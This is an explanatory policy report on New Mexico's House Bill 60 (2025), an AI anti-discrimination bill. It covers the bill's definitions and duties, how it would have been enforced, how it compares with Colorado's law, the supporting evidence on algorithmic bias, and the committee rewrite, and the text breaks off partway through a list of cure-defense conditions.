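# New Mexico House Bill 60 (2025), the Artificial Intelligence Act

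## What the bill would have required

House Bill 60, the Artificial Intelligence Act, came before the New Mexico Legislature in its 2025 session. It covered AI systems that influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and legal services. The makers of these systems, and the people and organizations using them, would have had to take reasonable care to protect New Mexico residents from discrimination. Christine Chandler, a Democratic state representative, led the bill, with Andrea Romero, Debra M. Sariñana and Linda M. Trujillo as co-sponsors. Chandler insisted that it was more than "a message bill," according to *Anti-algorithmic discrimination bill introduced to New Mexico Legislature* in The Daily Lobo, the University of New Mexico's student newspaper. The bill cleared two House committees but died without a vote of the full House.

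The sponsors filed the introduced bill, the New Mexico Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), in January. It set the basic design, most of which came from a 2024 Colorado law. In February the House Judiciary Committee replaced it with a committee substitute, a rewritten text that keeps the original bill's number. The substitute changed, among other things, who counted as a user of AI.

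### Where the bill came from

New Mexico had almost no AI law at the time. The Rio Rancho Observer counted one non-funding law with AI content from 2023, which updated rules on commercial transactions, and one from 2024, on disclosing AI in political advertisements (*Watch out for AI bills in the 2025 Legislature*).

Lawmakers had spent much of 2024 hearing about AI. New Mexico's interim legislative committees take testimony between sessions and can endorse bills for the next one. Sariñana chaired the science and technology committee that year, and Chandler was an advisory member. According to the Rio Rancho Observer, around half of the committee's presentations concerned AI or related advanced technology.

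The minutes are in the New Mexico Legislature's *2024 Interim Final Report*. On May 1 Melanie Moses, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, urged "guardrails" and asked for transparency about algorithms that affect people's freedom, finances, health and safety. The committee chose to start with the government's own use of AI and turn to private companies if time allowed. On July 29 Cristopher Moore of the Santa Fe Institute, a research center, told the committee about public agencies elsewhere that had relied on software for decisions on policing and services. A legislative drafter then outlined House Bill 184, Chandler's 2024 bill on government AI, and Alisa Lauer, chief of staff in the House majority's leadership office, outlined the new Colorado law. The minutes list Chandler as absent that day, and the committee considered no bills for endorsement. The hearings are therefore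 better evidence of how the Colorado model reached the legislature than of who decided to copy it.

### Which systems and decisions it covered

What the bill would have covered depended on several definitions that build on one another. For example, suppose the bill had become law as introduced and it is April 2027. A property company in Albuquerque with 80 full-time employees advertises an apartment. A woman applies and pays a $50 fee. The company enters her details into tenant-screening software that it licenses from an outside vendor, and the software returns a low score. A leasing agent, who has also looked at her pay stubs, turns her down.

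The bill would have applied only to software that counts as an "artificial intelligence system", which it defined as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model that learned its scoring from past tenancies clearly fits this definition. A fixed rule, such as rejecting anyone who earns less than three times the rent, arguably doesn't, because it infers nothing.

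The bill defined a "consequential decision" as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a New Mexico resident gets something in any of seven areas, including housing, or on its cost or terms. The company's refusal would count, and so would a demand for a much larger deposit.

The bill would have classified an AI system as a "high-risk artificial intelligence system" if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one, and most of the bill's duties depended on that classification. An AI output could be a substantial factor in two ways. It could assist in the decision and be capable of "altering, advising or influencing" the outcome, or it could be a score, label, prediction or similar output about a person that someone used as a basis, a partial basis or a recommendation for the decision. The screening score would qualify as a "partial basis"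 however much weight the agent gave to the pay stubs.

The high-risk label depended on how a system was used, so it could apply to a general-purpose product. In *Bill Analysis*, a staff review for the Legislative Education Study Committee, Bedeaux (2025) warned that if even one person used ChatGPT for a consequential decision, ChatGPT would apparently become high-risk and its maker, OpenAI, would have new duties.

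The bill's definition of a high-risk system excluded systems for narrow procedural tasks and systems that look for patterns in past decisions without replacing a human assessment. It also listed 18 excluded technologies, from calculators and spreadsheets to spam filters and some chatbots, but this list exempted nothing. A listed technology lost its exclusion if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, and a system that did neither was never high-risk.

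The bill defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment or impact, resulting from the use of an AI system, that disfavors someone because of race, disability, age, gender, national origin, proficiency in English or another protected characteristic. The word "unlawful" ties the definition to existing civil rights law. The bill would have left that law's prohibitions unchanged and added a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against algorithmic discrimination. The definition excluded a company's own testing for bias and the use of AI solely to widen a pool of applicants for diversity.

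### What the software maker would have owed

The vendor is a "developer", meaning anyone who makes an AI system or substantially modifies one. It must use reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination from the intended and contracted uses of its software. It must also give the property company enough documentation to use the product responsibly: its purpose and limitations, the performance and bias metrics the vendor applied, the steps the vendor took against discrimination, and instructions for use and monitoring. The vendor must publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it manages their risks on its website, and update that summary within 90 days of a substantial modification.

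The most demanding document is a "high-level summary" of the training data, which has nine parts:

1. the sources or owners of the data, and whether the vendor bought or licensed them
2. the factors, including facts about individuals, that the system uses to produce its scores
3. the demographic groups in the data, with the proportion of each age, ethnic, gender or racial group
4. the types of data points and labels
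5. whether any of the data are under copyright, trademark or patent
6. any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
7. the period of collection
8. the places of collection, including whether the data came only from New Mexico, only from other states or from both
9. anything else that the State Department of Justice, the attorney general's office, adds by rule

For tenant screening, the third and eighth items would have been the most revealing, because they would have shown the Albuquerque company whether the vendor had trained its model on renters who resemble its own applicants. But the summary would have gone only to the company and, on request, to the State Department of Justice, not to the applicant. The vendor could also have withheld trade secrets, and it would probably have claimed that the factors behind a proprietary score were trade secrets.

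A separate duty applies after a "risk incident", which occurs when the vendor discovers, or a user credibly reports, that the software has caused or probably caused algorithmic discrimination. The vendor then has 90 days to disclose the known and foreseeable risks to the State Department of Justice and to every customer it knows of. If the Albuquerque company reported on June 1, 2027 that the software was marking down applicants because of their national origin, the deadline would be August 30.

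### What the landlord would have owed

The property company is a "deployer", which the introduced bill defined as anyone who uses an AI system. It too must use reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination, and the sentence imposing this duty does not limit it to high-risk systems. For its screening software, the company must also run a risk management program that identifies the people and procedures for finding and reducing discrimination. The program must meet standards that the State Department of Justice would set by rule.

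The company would have had to complete a written impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, its discrimination risks and the steps taken against them, its performance metrics, the demographic make-up of the test data, and the company's monitoring after deployment. The company would have had to keep the records for three years after it stopped using the software. It would also have had to check by March 1, 2027 that none of its high-risk systems was causing discrimination.

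A landlord with fewer than 50 full-time employees could have skipped the impact assessment if it did not train the software on its own data, used it only as the developer intended and gave consumers any assessment the developer had supplied. The software would also have had to keep learning from other sources of data. The landlord would still have had to maintain the risk program, post a statement about its AI systems on its website and give applicants all the notices.

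Those notices are the part of the bill that the applicant would have noticed. Before the decision, the company must tell her that it will use the software, what the software does, what decision is at stake and how to reach the company. After the rejection it must give her:

- the principal reasons, how far and in what way the score contributed, and the source and type of the data behind it
- a chance to correct wrong personal data
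- an appeal, with human review if technically feasible

This is how she would discover and correct the error if the vendor's records confused her with someone of the same name who was once evicted. She would have had all of these rights even if the software had scored her accurately and without discrimination.

The bill would have required the first notice to come before the decision, but it set no deadline for the reasons, the correction or the appeal, even though an apartment can be rented to someone else within a week. A company that discovered algorithmic discrimination, however, would have had to notify the State Department of Justice within 90 days at most. The company would have had no express duty to tell the vendor, although a report from a user was one of the two events that would have started the vendor's own 90-day period.

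### Exemptions

The bill would have exempted systems that a federal agency had authorized and that met federal standards at least as strict as the bill's. It would also have exempted research to support federal certification and certain health care recommendations that a provider must act on. It would have treated banks and credit unions as compliant if their regulators already required equivalent safeguards, including regular audits for discrimination. Anyone claiming an exemption would have had to prove that they qualified for it.

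The broadest exemption covered work under a contract with any federal agency. This matters in New Mexico because contractors run the Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories there for the US Department of Energy. The exemption did not cover high-risk systems for employment or housing decisions, so a laboratory contractor that screened job applicants with AI would have had to comply.

### Enforcement and the Unfair Practices Act

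The duties would have taken effect on July 1, 2026, and the State Department of Justice would have had until January 1, 2027 to issue rules. The department could not have enforced the act, and consumers could not have sued under it, until the rules were issued, so the duties might have been in effect for six months before either was possible.

The bill would have given a company a defense in cases brought by the state if the company had found and cured the violation through user feedback, internal review or adversarial testing, and had also followed a risk management framework designated by the department. The defense would not have applied to private suits.

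A consumer could have asked a district court for declaratory or injunctive relief, plus attorney fees. A judge could have ruled that a company had broken the law, or ordered it to give the reasons for its decision and hear the consumer's appeal, but could not have awarded damages under this provision. The enforcement section also made every violation of the act an unfair practice, enforceable under the Unfair Practices Act, New Mexico's general consumer protection statute, which does provide for damages.

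House Bill 60 set no fines of its own. Under New Mexico Statutes' *Private remedies* (2019), a person who loses money or property through an unlawful practice can recover the greater of actual damages or $100. If the violation was willful, the court may award up to the greater of three times actual damages or $300. A winning plaintiff also gets attorney fees. If the applicant can show that the violation cost her the $50 fee and $80 a month in extra rent for a year, her damages are $1,010, or up to $3,030 for a willful violation. If she lost only the fee, she gets $100, or up to $300. The state can seek up to $5,000 per willful violation, according to New Mexico Statutes' *Civil penalty* (2026).

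These sums are small for a company, but attorney fees can be larger. In *Atherton v. Gopin*, a case summarized on the New Mexico Statutes page, the plaintiff recovered $5,200 and the court awarded $39,608.40 in attorney fees. *Senate Bill 318*, a firearms and consumer protection bill from the same session, proposed raising the minimum damages from $100 to $10,000.

It is less clear whether the applicant could have collected. The notes to New Mexico Statutes' *Definitions* (2024) cite decisions that allow only buyers of goods or services to sue, though decisions differ on business competitors, and she never rented the apartment. Her best argument is that she paid for the application. The statute's current list of unfair practices also includes charging an applicant a fee that is unlawful under the state's landlord-tenant statutes, so it already covers some conduct toward applicants. She would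 also have to link a loss to the violation, which is hard if the company only omitted a notice. Courts have disagreed about plaintiffs who lost nothing. One decision allowed the $100 anyway, while another required actual damages for any financial recovery.

The bill also had a drafting problem. It declared its violations unfair practices, but the Unfair Practices Act covers acts "specifically declared unlawful" under that act, and House Bill 60 did not amend that act's list. A court would probably have given the clause effect, since it would otherwise do nothing. The clause might then have allowed private suits as early as July 2026, because the wait for rules applied only to the remedies in House Bill 60 itself.

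Damages in class actions would have been limited, because only named plaintiffs can claim the statutory minimum. Other class members get only their actual damages, and the New Mexico Court of Appeals confirmed in *Arguedas v. Seawright* that members without a loss get nothing. If a company failed to notify a thousand applicants, for example, they could not each have collected the $100 minimum through a class action. Overall, the clause would have exposed companies to modest individual awards and potentially large legal fees.

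### How it compared with Colorado's law

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-205 on May 17, 2024, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the law, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The full text, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), set February 1, 2026 as the start date for its main duties. House Bill 60 took its definitions of an AI system and of algorithmic discrimination almost word for word from the Colorado act, along with the list of 18 technologies. The split between developers and deployers, the yearly impact assessments, the notices and appeals, and the 90-day reports also come from that act.

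House Bill 60 left out one of the main protections for business in Colorado's law, a rebuttable presumption that a company had used reasonable care if it met the law's requirements and the attorney general's rules. A Colorado court would start from that presumption, and the attorney general would have to disprove it. Under House Bill 60, the Albuquerque company could complete every assessment, send every notice and still have to defend its overall care as reasonable. The bill's enforcement section nonetheless refers to a "rebuttable presumption" established by the Artificial Intelligence Act, apparently a leftover from the Colorado text.

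The bill would have required more detail about training data than Colorado's law. Colorado also required "high-level summaries" of the data but never defined them, so New Mexico's sponsors added a nine-part list to define what the summaries meant.

Coverage of public bodies is harder to compare. Colorado's law defines developers and deployers as persons "doing business in this state", a limit that House Bill 60 lacked. Bedeaux concluded that the Colorado wording apparently excludes state agencies and public schools, while New Mexico's would include them and could reach individual students and teachers. A university that used AI to score scholarship applications would have had to give applicants the same notices as the landlord. The two may differ less than Bedeaux concluded, because Colorado's list of consequential decisions includes essential government services, a category that House Bill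 60 dropped, and the interim committee's minutes describe the Colorado law as covering government as well as private companies. Even in New Mexico, it was doubtful that public bodies could be made liable for damages, because a state court had held that the New Mexico lottery is not a "person" under the Unfair Practices Act.

Several smaller differences cut both ways:

| | House Bill 60 as introduced | Colorado's act as enacted |
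|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI output | A "partial basis" for the decision is enough | Must be "a basis" for the decision, or capable of altering it |
| Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Can be exempt from impact assessments | Can be exempt from impact assessments, the risk program and the website statement |
| Federal contract work | Exempt for any agency, except employment and housing systems | Exempt for Commerce, Defense and NASA only, with the same exception |
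| Insurers | No special provision | In compliance if subject to Colorado's rules on insurers' algorithms |
| Changes that do not count as a substantial modification | Must meet any one of four conditions | Must meet all four conditions |
| Risk management standard | Set by the State Department of Justice | A recognized national or international framework, or one the attorney general designates |

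House Bill 60 differed most sharply from Colorado's act in allowing individuals to sue. Both texts treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, but Colorado gave its attorney general exclusive authority to enforce the act and ruled out private suits over violations. A rejected rental applicant in Denver could use the company's appeal process and complain to the attorney general, while one in Albuquerque could have hired a lawyer and sued, with the prospect that the landlord or the vendor would pay the legal fees.

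## The case for the bill

Supporters of House Bill 60 accepted that civil rights law already covered decisions involving AI. They argued that few people could use that law, because rejected applicants rarely learn that software scored them or why they scored badly. The bill would have given them that information and a way to act on it.

Chandler told The Daily Lobo that she wanted to reduce the harm from algorithms that are biased or rely on inaccurate information. In July 2025, after the bill had died, she said lawmakers had to think "more broadly in terms of protecting our citizens from risk", according to KUNM's *Lawmakers debate how, and if, to regulate AI* (2025). She wanted developers to make sure their products "kind of meet the good housekeeping seal of approval", according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Rep. Chris Chandler Emphasizes Need To Regulate AI During Two Day Meeting*.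 Her bill would have done less than that, because it required no outside body to test or approve a product and left developers and deployers to assess their own systems.

Most of the organized support came from national groups. Consumer Reports (2025), a nonprofit that tests products, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025), an association of consumer organizations, wrote letters of support on February 22, 2025. Williams (2025), a law fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote two days later and, according to EPIC (2025), also testified for the bill. The Transparency Coalition (TCAI), which campaigns for AI disclosure rules, sent an adviser to testify alongside Chandler and Cristopher Moore, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. TCAI's article on the hearing, *New Mexico is quietly launching one of the best AI transparency bills* (2025), described House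 Bill 60 as an improvement on Colorado's law.

No New Mexico civil rights, labor or legal aid group appears to have taken a public position on House Bill 60. The League of Women Voters of New Mexico's *Legislative Tracking* (2025) covers dozens of bills from the session but not this one. In its review *2025 Session* (2025), the LGBTQ group Equality New Mexico lists two data privacy bills among its priorities but not House Bill 60. The New Mexico Federation of Labor opposed a federal proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, which is a separate question. Local groups that help tenants and workers could have told the committees how often New Mexico residents try to bring such cases and give up. Without their testimony, the claim that these cases are hard to bring rested on general reasoning.

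### Why existing law was not enough

Consumer Reports called the bill "an essential patch" for the state's civil rights and consumer protection laws. It said cases over AI decisions are hard to bring because the systems are "black boxes" and because they replace human decision-makers who have intent.

A black box is a system whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Often the company using it can't explain them either. As Moore told legislators in 2024, according to The Durango Herald, many of these systems follow rules that no programmer wrote. The software derives them from past data.

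Someone who alleges deliberate discrimination generally has to show that a decision-maker meant to discriminate. This is hard when the decision relied on software, because software has no intentions and a leasing agent who relied on its score can truthfully deny meaning to discriminate. The law sometimes lets a plaintiff rely on unequal results instead, but she then needs data on how the software scored other applicants.

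The rental applicant in Albuquerque would have faced all of these obstacles. The bill's duties match them fairly closely:

| What she lacks | What the bill would have provided | What she would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that software scored her | A notice before the decision | Any sign of whether the software is biased |
| The reason for her rejection | The main reasons, the score's role and the source of the data | Details that the company withholds as trade secrets |
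| A way to fix a mistake | Correction of her data and an appeal | Human review, if it is not technically feasible |
| Evidence of a pattern | Impact assessments, data summaries and reports of discrimination to the state | Direct access to most of these records |
| Money for a lawyer | Attorney fees if she wins | Certainty that she will win |

Evidence of a pattern matters most for a discrimination claim. A letter may accurately give a short credit history as the reason an applicant was rejected, but she can't learn from it whether the software rejects immigrants with short credit histories more often than it should. The company's impact assessment might show this. The bill exempted assessments submitted to the State Department of Justice from public records requests, but that exemption would probably not have stopped her from demanding the company's own copy in a lawsuit. The notices would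 have given her grounds for suspicion, which she could then have tested in court. Consumer Reports similarly said the bill would help people understand whether a biased or faulty system had judged them.

Moore also warned that many systems may be inaccurate for a population with New Mexico's racial and economic make-up, because developers train them on data that comes from other states and is often several years old. The bill's disclosures about the origin of training and test data would have helped companies check for this problem.

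The biggest remaining gap in House Bill 60 was its trade secret exception, which required a company only to tell the consumer that it was withholding something and on what basis. Melanie Moses, the University of New Mexico computer scientist who addressed the interim committee in May 2024, had opposed any such exception for decisions that affect a person's freedom or finances, according to News From The States' *AI expert tells New Mexico lawmakers to go further with regulation*. She also said that the state should not allow models that nobody can explain to make such decisions.

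According to NM Political Report's *Legislators hear talk on AI transparency measures* (2024), Alisa Lauer, the House majority's chief of staff, saw similar problems in Colorado's law: weak enforcement, a reliance on self-assessment and loopholes that let companies hide evidence of discrimination. House Bill 60 addressed the enforcement problem by letting individuals sue, but it did much less about self-assessment.

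The Transparency Coalition also appealed to businesses. Its FAQ, *The New Mexico Artificial Intelligence Act (HB 60) explained in plain language* (2025), said that developers and deployers wanted "rules of the road" so that they could invest sensibly and careless competitors would not undercut them. The coalition named no company that had asked for such rules.

### The evidence they cited

Supporters offered many examples, some more relevant to the bill than others. Consumer Reports described a résumé screening program whose two predictors of good job performance were having played high school lacrosse and being named Jared. Another assessment gave a high English score to someone who had answered only in German. A program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

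The German and sepsis examples are about software that doesn't work, but the bill's duty of care covered only discrimination. A product that worked equally badly for every group could have satisfied that duty, although people affected by its errors would still have received notices and been able to appeal.

The Daily Lobo cited COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. A 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black people almost twice as often as white people. COMPAS falls outside the bill's scope because none of the bill's seven areas includes bail or sentencing. The newspaper's second example, an Amazon hiring tool that was biased against women, is clearly covered by the bill.

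The Consumer Federation of America gave the longest list of evidence. It cited a study of 57,000 people's health records, which found that an algorithm had unfairly kept Black patients from receiving kidney transplants, and research on bias in hiring, lending, school grading and advertising. It also cited polls, including a 2024 Gallup survey in which only 2% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The research is better evidence of discrimination than the polls, which are evidence of public worry.

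Williams wrote that AI had already led to wrongful denials of housing, medical coverage, jobs and loans. Two of the four news reports she linked to covered lawsuits over tenant screening and health insurance, respectively. Lawsuits start as allegations, and these also show that some people were able to sue under existing law. None of the three letters described a case from New Mexico.

### The health care algorithm

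The strongest evidence in the letters is a study that both Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation cited. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that helped hospitals choose patients for programs that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. Researchers can rarely study such software closely because its makers keep it private, but this team obtained detailed data on a system in live use. The industry estimated that such tools were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to the copy of the paper in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

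The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the extra care, and those between the 55th and 96th percentiles could qualify with a doctor's input, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. If the score measured medical need equally well for both groups, their health should have been about the same.

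At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, and the researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% without the bias.

The cause was that the software predicted future health care costs, which its designers had used as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so their care cost less, and the software scored them as healthier than they were. Using costs had looked reasonable because sicker people usually cost more. The software also predicted costs accurately for both groups, so anyone who checked it only against costs would have found nothing wrong.

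The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tested a version that predicted a mix of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth, or 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. The original findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical center, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so they can't show how common such bias is. But the manufacturer's check makes it unlikely that the problem was limited to that hospital.

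The study strongly supports the case for disclosure, because neither a patient nor her lawyer could have discovered this bias from her score alone. It is less clear whether House Bill 60 would have exposed it. The bill required a hospital's impact assessment to describe how the hospital measured performance but did not specify which measures to use, so a hospital could have measured accuracy against cost and reported good results. The developer's data summary seems more likely to have revealed the problem, because it had to describe the labels in the training data. Those labels would have shown that the software was predicting cost, though someone at the hospital would still have had to see why that mattered.

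The bill would have been more useful after the discovery, because the manufacturer would have had to warn its other customers. Even then, the manufacturer could have argued that the disparity was not "unlawful".

### Newer evidence on hiring

Models have changed a great deal since then, and recent results are less one-sided. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as résumé screeners. Using about 6,000 real job postings, they created pairs of fictitious applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant.

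The one model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, chose applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, somewhat more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large companies. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. The 2023 model also favored men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender bias favored women.

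These results weaken the simplest version of the supporters' argument, that AI copies old prejudices. An employer that replaced its recruiters with one of the four neutral models might discriminate less. But the results strengthen the case for testing, since an employer can't guess the direction of its model's bias, and a popular model has the same bias at every company that uses it. House Bill 60 would have applied to bias in either direction, because its definition covered anyone disfavored on the basis of race or gender.

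An important limit of the experiment is that it tested models with a short standard instruction, while employers often buy finished products that have their own data and rules. It also can't show how many real applicants lost out on a job, because it measured only how a model responds to names.

Gao and colleagues also report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Workday, which makes hiring software, to face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The plaintiffs reached this stage without a law like House Bill 60. Still, the researchers describe the case as the first to target algorithmic hiring so broadly, which suggests that such cases remain rare, as Consumer Reports had argued.

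### A duty of care or a ban

EPIC and Consumer Reports supported the bill, though both would have preferred it to ban algorithmic discrimination outright rather than only require reasonable care to prevent it.

The difference would matter if the Albuquerque landlord did everything the bill required and the software still unlawfully disadvantaged applicants because of their national origin. The landlord could win under a duty of care, because the court would consider how the landlord behaved, but would lose under a ban, because the court would consider what the software did.

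Consumer Reports argued that a ban would match existing civil rights laws, avoid confusion about which legal standard applied, and make clear that "no amount of discrimination is legal" even for a careful company. The worry about confusion is reasonable, but the bill provided some protection by stating that it did not affect any other legal right or claim. The applicant could still have sued the landlord under ordinary housing discrimination law, and reasonable care under House Bill 60 would not have been a defense.

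A ban would also have added less to existing law than it seems to, because it would have covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. It would probably have mainly affected software vendors, who are harder to hold liable under laws written for landlords and employers.

The health care study illustrates the argument for a duty of care. The designers made a choice that seemed sensible, and the harm was hard to see. A ban would have made them liable from the first day, while a duty of care would have made them liable once they should have foreseen the problem, as they certainly should have after the study came out in 2019. The duty of care is fairer to the designers but worse for the patients who missed out before then. Consumer Reports accepted this weaker standard as a compromise.

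In its letter, the Consumer Federation of America praised House Bill 60 as a compromise that "prohibits the sale and use of systems that cause discrimination". Neither the introduced bill nor the New Mexico Legislature's *House Judiciary Committee Substitute for House Bill 60* (2025) contains this prohibition. The closest provision in either text requires deployers to review their high-risk systems once to "ensure" that they are not causing algorithmic discrimination, and it does not apply to sales. Under the substitute, a deployer that has cause to believe that discrimination exists must use "reasonable efforts to mitigate" the effects, but the substitute does not require it to stop using the system.

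## The case against the bill, and how the committee rewrite answered it

On January 30, 2025, four national business groups wrote to Joanne Ferrary, the chair of the House Consumer and Public Affairs Committee, about the introduced bill. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *US Chamber HB 60 1 30 25*, urged the committee not to pass the bill as drafted. The Electronic Transactions Association's *ETA Concerns With HB 60* (2025) set out the payments industry's objections in more detail. Wilson (2025) raised "serious concerns" for the Software & Information Industry Association, which has about 375 member companies. The fourth letter, *BSA Letter to New Mexico House Consumer and Public Affairs Committee* (2025), came from the Business Software Alliance, which represents makers of business software.

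State agencies had sent the legislature their own analyses earlier in January. When the House Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill in February, it accepted several of the complaints that the bill was too broad. But it left the bill about as strict as before, or made it stricter, on lawsuits, small firms and public bodies.

### How much the software has to matter

Wilson called the definition of "substantial factor" very broad. She pointed to Virginia's House Bill 2094, which covered an AI output only if it was the "principal basis" for a decision and could alter the outcome. The New Mexico Legislature's committee substitute dropped the half of the definition covering outputs that merely assist in a decision and could influence it. It was still broader than Virginia's bill because it covered any score or recommendation that someone uses as "a basis or partial basis".

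Suppose an employer buys software that gives every résumé a score out of 100, and a recruiter sees the score but may ignore it:

| | She reads the score and ignores it | She weighs it along with experience and references | She rejects everyone below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced bill | Arguably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Committee substitute | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Virginia's bill | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |

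The committee's change would have made little difference before a hiring decision. The employer would have had to send the first notice before it could know whether the recruiter would rely on the score, so a cautious employer would have notified every applicant. After a rejection, the employer could have argued that the recruiter ignored the score, and the applicant would have struggled to disprove it. Virginia's wording would have let employers make that kind of argument far more often, because few recruiters would call a score their main reason. The committee's version seems the better compromise, since an employer could not have avoided its requirements just by considering a second factor.

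The old test was also hard to apply. Curry and Thackaberry (2025) wrote in *Agency Bill Analysis* that none of the state Health Care Authority's AI was high-risk, because it provided information to assist decisions but did not make them. Yet the introduced bill expressly covered outputs that assist in a decision, if they could influence it. If a large agency could overlook this, small companies probably would have too.

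Wilson also complained that the bill had no exemptions for "sufficient human review" or a "preparatory task", both of which she said were in the European Union's AI Act. She was only partly right. The introduced bill used the words "sufficient human review" in its exclusion for systems that look for patterns in past decisions, but it had no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews. Such an exemption would have removed much of the bill's effect, because it could have covered cases like that of the leasing agent in Albuquerque, who reviewed the applicant's score before turning her down.

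The committee then deleted the pattern exclusion and the one for narrow procedural tasks, so on this point the rewrite left Wilson worse off than the original bill had. The change was easy to miss, and *Fiscal Impact Report* (Hilla, 2025), a Legislative Finance Committee review of the substitute, still listed narrow procedural tasks as excluded.

### Which technologies the committee let out

The substitute narrowed the definition of AI to systems that use machine learning (statistical models that software builds from data) and systems that their developers market or document as using AI or machine learning. A landlord's fixed rule about income was arguably outside the old definition and would clearly be outside the new one unless the developer marketed it as AI.

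In *Agency Bill Analysis*, a review for the state Department of Information Technology, Clack (2025) warned that the high-risk definition might apply to nearly all the generative AI that public bodies deploy. The new definition did not resolve this concern because it still covered generative AI, which is a form of machine learning.

The Electronic Transactions Association made a better point about the drafting. The bill excluded a list of technologies, but one clause withdrew the exclusion in consequential decisions, which the association said would "essentially negate the exclusions". The association misquoted the clause slightly but was right about its effect. The committee deleted the clause and revised the list, so the 17 technologies that remained were exempt even when they made consequential decisions.

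The committee also went further than the association had asked. The introduced bill had excluded anti-fraud technology only if it did not use facial recognition, and the committee removed that condition. Suppose a bank's identity check compares a loan applicant's face with her driver's license, wrongly flags her as an impostor, and the bank refuses the loan. Under the substitute, the check would not be high-risk, so the bank would not have to give her notice, reasons or an appeal under the act. The association reasonably worried that advance notices could tip off criminals, and it also feared that criminals would abuse appeals. But the committee could have waived the advance notice and kept the applicant's right to challenge a mistake.

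Another item on the new list exempts "databases" without condition. The next item exempts database and spreadsheet technology that does "no more than organize data" the deployer already has, a limit that makes little sense if all databases are exempt. A tenant-screening vendor might have argued that its product was a database, although a court would probably have looked at what the product did.

The committee's chatbot exception was meant to keep ChatGPT from becoming high-risk just because one person used it for a consequential decision. It covers technology that communicates with consumers solely in natural language to inform them, answer questions or make recommendations. The consumer must have explicitly accepted a use policy, and the technology must not take autonomous action without the consumer's intervention. Bedeaux concluded that this appeared to exempt ChatGPT and fixed the problem.

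The exemption may be both too broad and too narrow. The bill defines a "consumer" as any New Mexico resident, which includes recruiters. An employer could therefore argue that a chatbot that ranks job applicants for a recruiter is exempt, because it is giving a consumer a recommendation. But a chatbot that also makes images would not qualify, because it does not communicate "solely" in language, nor would an AI agent that rejects applicants on its own, because it fails the condition on autonomous action.

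The committee also narrowed the definition of a deployer, the bill's term for a user. Bedeaux had warned that the introduced bill defined the term so broadly that the state could sue students and teachers. The substitute limited it to those who use a high-risk system to make a consequential decision about a New Mexico consumer. It also dropped "educational opportunity" from the list of consequential decisions, leaving "education enrollment" as the only education item. Career counseling and strategic planning, two of the uses that had worried Bedeaux, would probably no longer count, but scholarship decisions might, because they affect the cost of enrolling.

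The committee did not accept every request to narrow the bill. The Electronic Transactions Association wanted it to cover "a consumer lending decision" instead of financial services in general, to spare low-risk uses such as sorting expenses for tax purposes. The committee kept the broader wording, but sorting expenses would rarely have had the "material legal or similarly significant effect" that the definition required. The Business Software Alliance has sought a different limit in Massachusetts, where it recommended covering only decisions that result in someone getting or being denied housing, a job or another listed benefit. New Mexico's substitute also covered cost and terms, so a demand for a larger deposit would have counted.

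### Lawsuits and the chance to fix mistakes

The business groups objected strongly to private lawsuits. Richards wrote that such lawsuits have "a long track record of abuse, particularly against small businesses", but gave no example. The Electronic Transactions Association argued that the state was better placed to enforce the law because individuals would struggle to work out how their data had affected an AI system. Supporters cited the same difficulty as a reason to give individuals more information.

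A stronger version of the objection is that a company might settle a weak claim over a missing notice because it would have to pay the plaintiff's lawyer if it lost. The committee still kept the right to sue for a court order and the clause that made violations enforceable under the Unfair Practices Act.

Companies hoped for some protection in return for following the rules. The Electronic Transactions Association thanked the legislature for a "rebuttable presumption" and asked that it extend to companies that complete impact assessments. But the introduced bill mentioned such a presumption without creating one. The committee changed the phrase to "affirmative defense presumption" but still did not establish any presumption or defense.

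The association was also grateful for the chance to cure violations, and here the committee took away most of what the introduced bill had offered. Under that bill, a company could defend itself against the state at any time if it had found and cured the violation and followed an approved risk framework. The substitute limited the defense to one year after the State Department of Justice issued its rules and required a company to meet all five of these conditions:

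1. The company discovers the violation through adversarial testing, red teaming (simulated attacks) or internal review.
2. It reports and cures the violation within seven days of the violation.
3. It follows a risk management framework that the department has designated.
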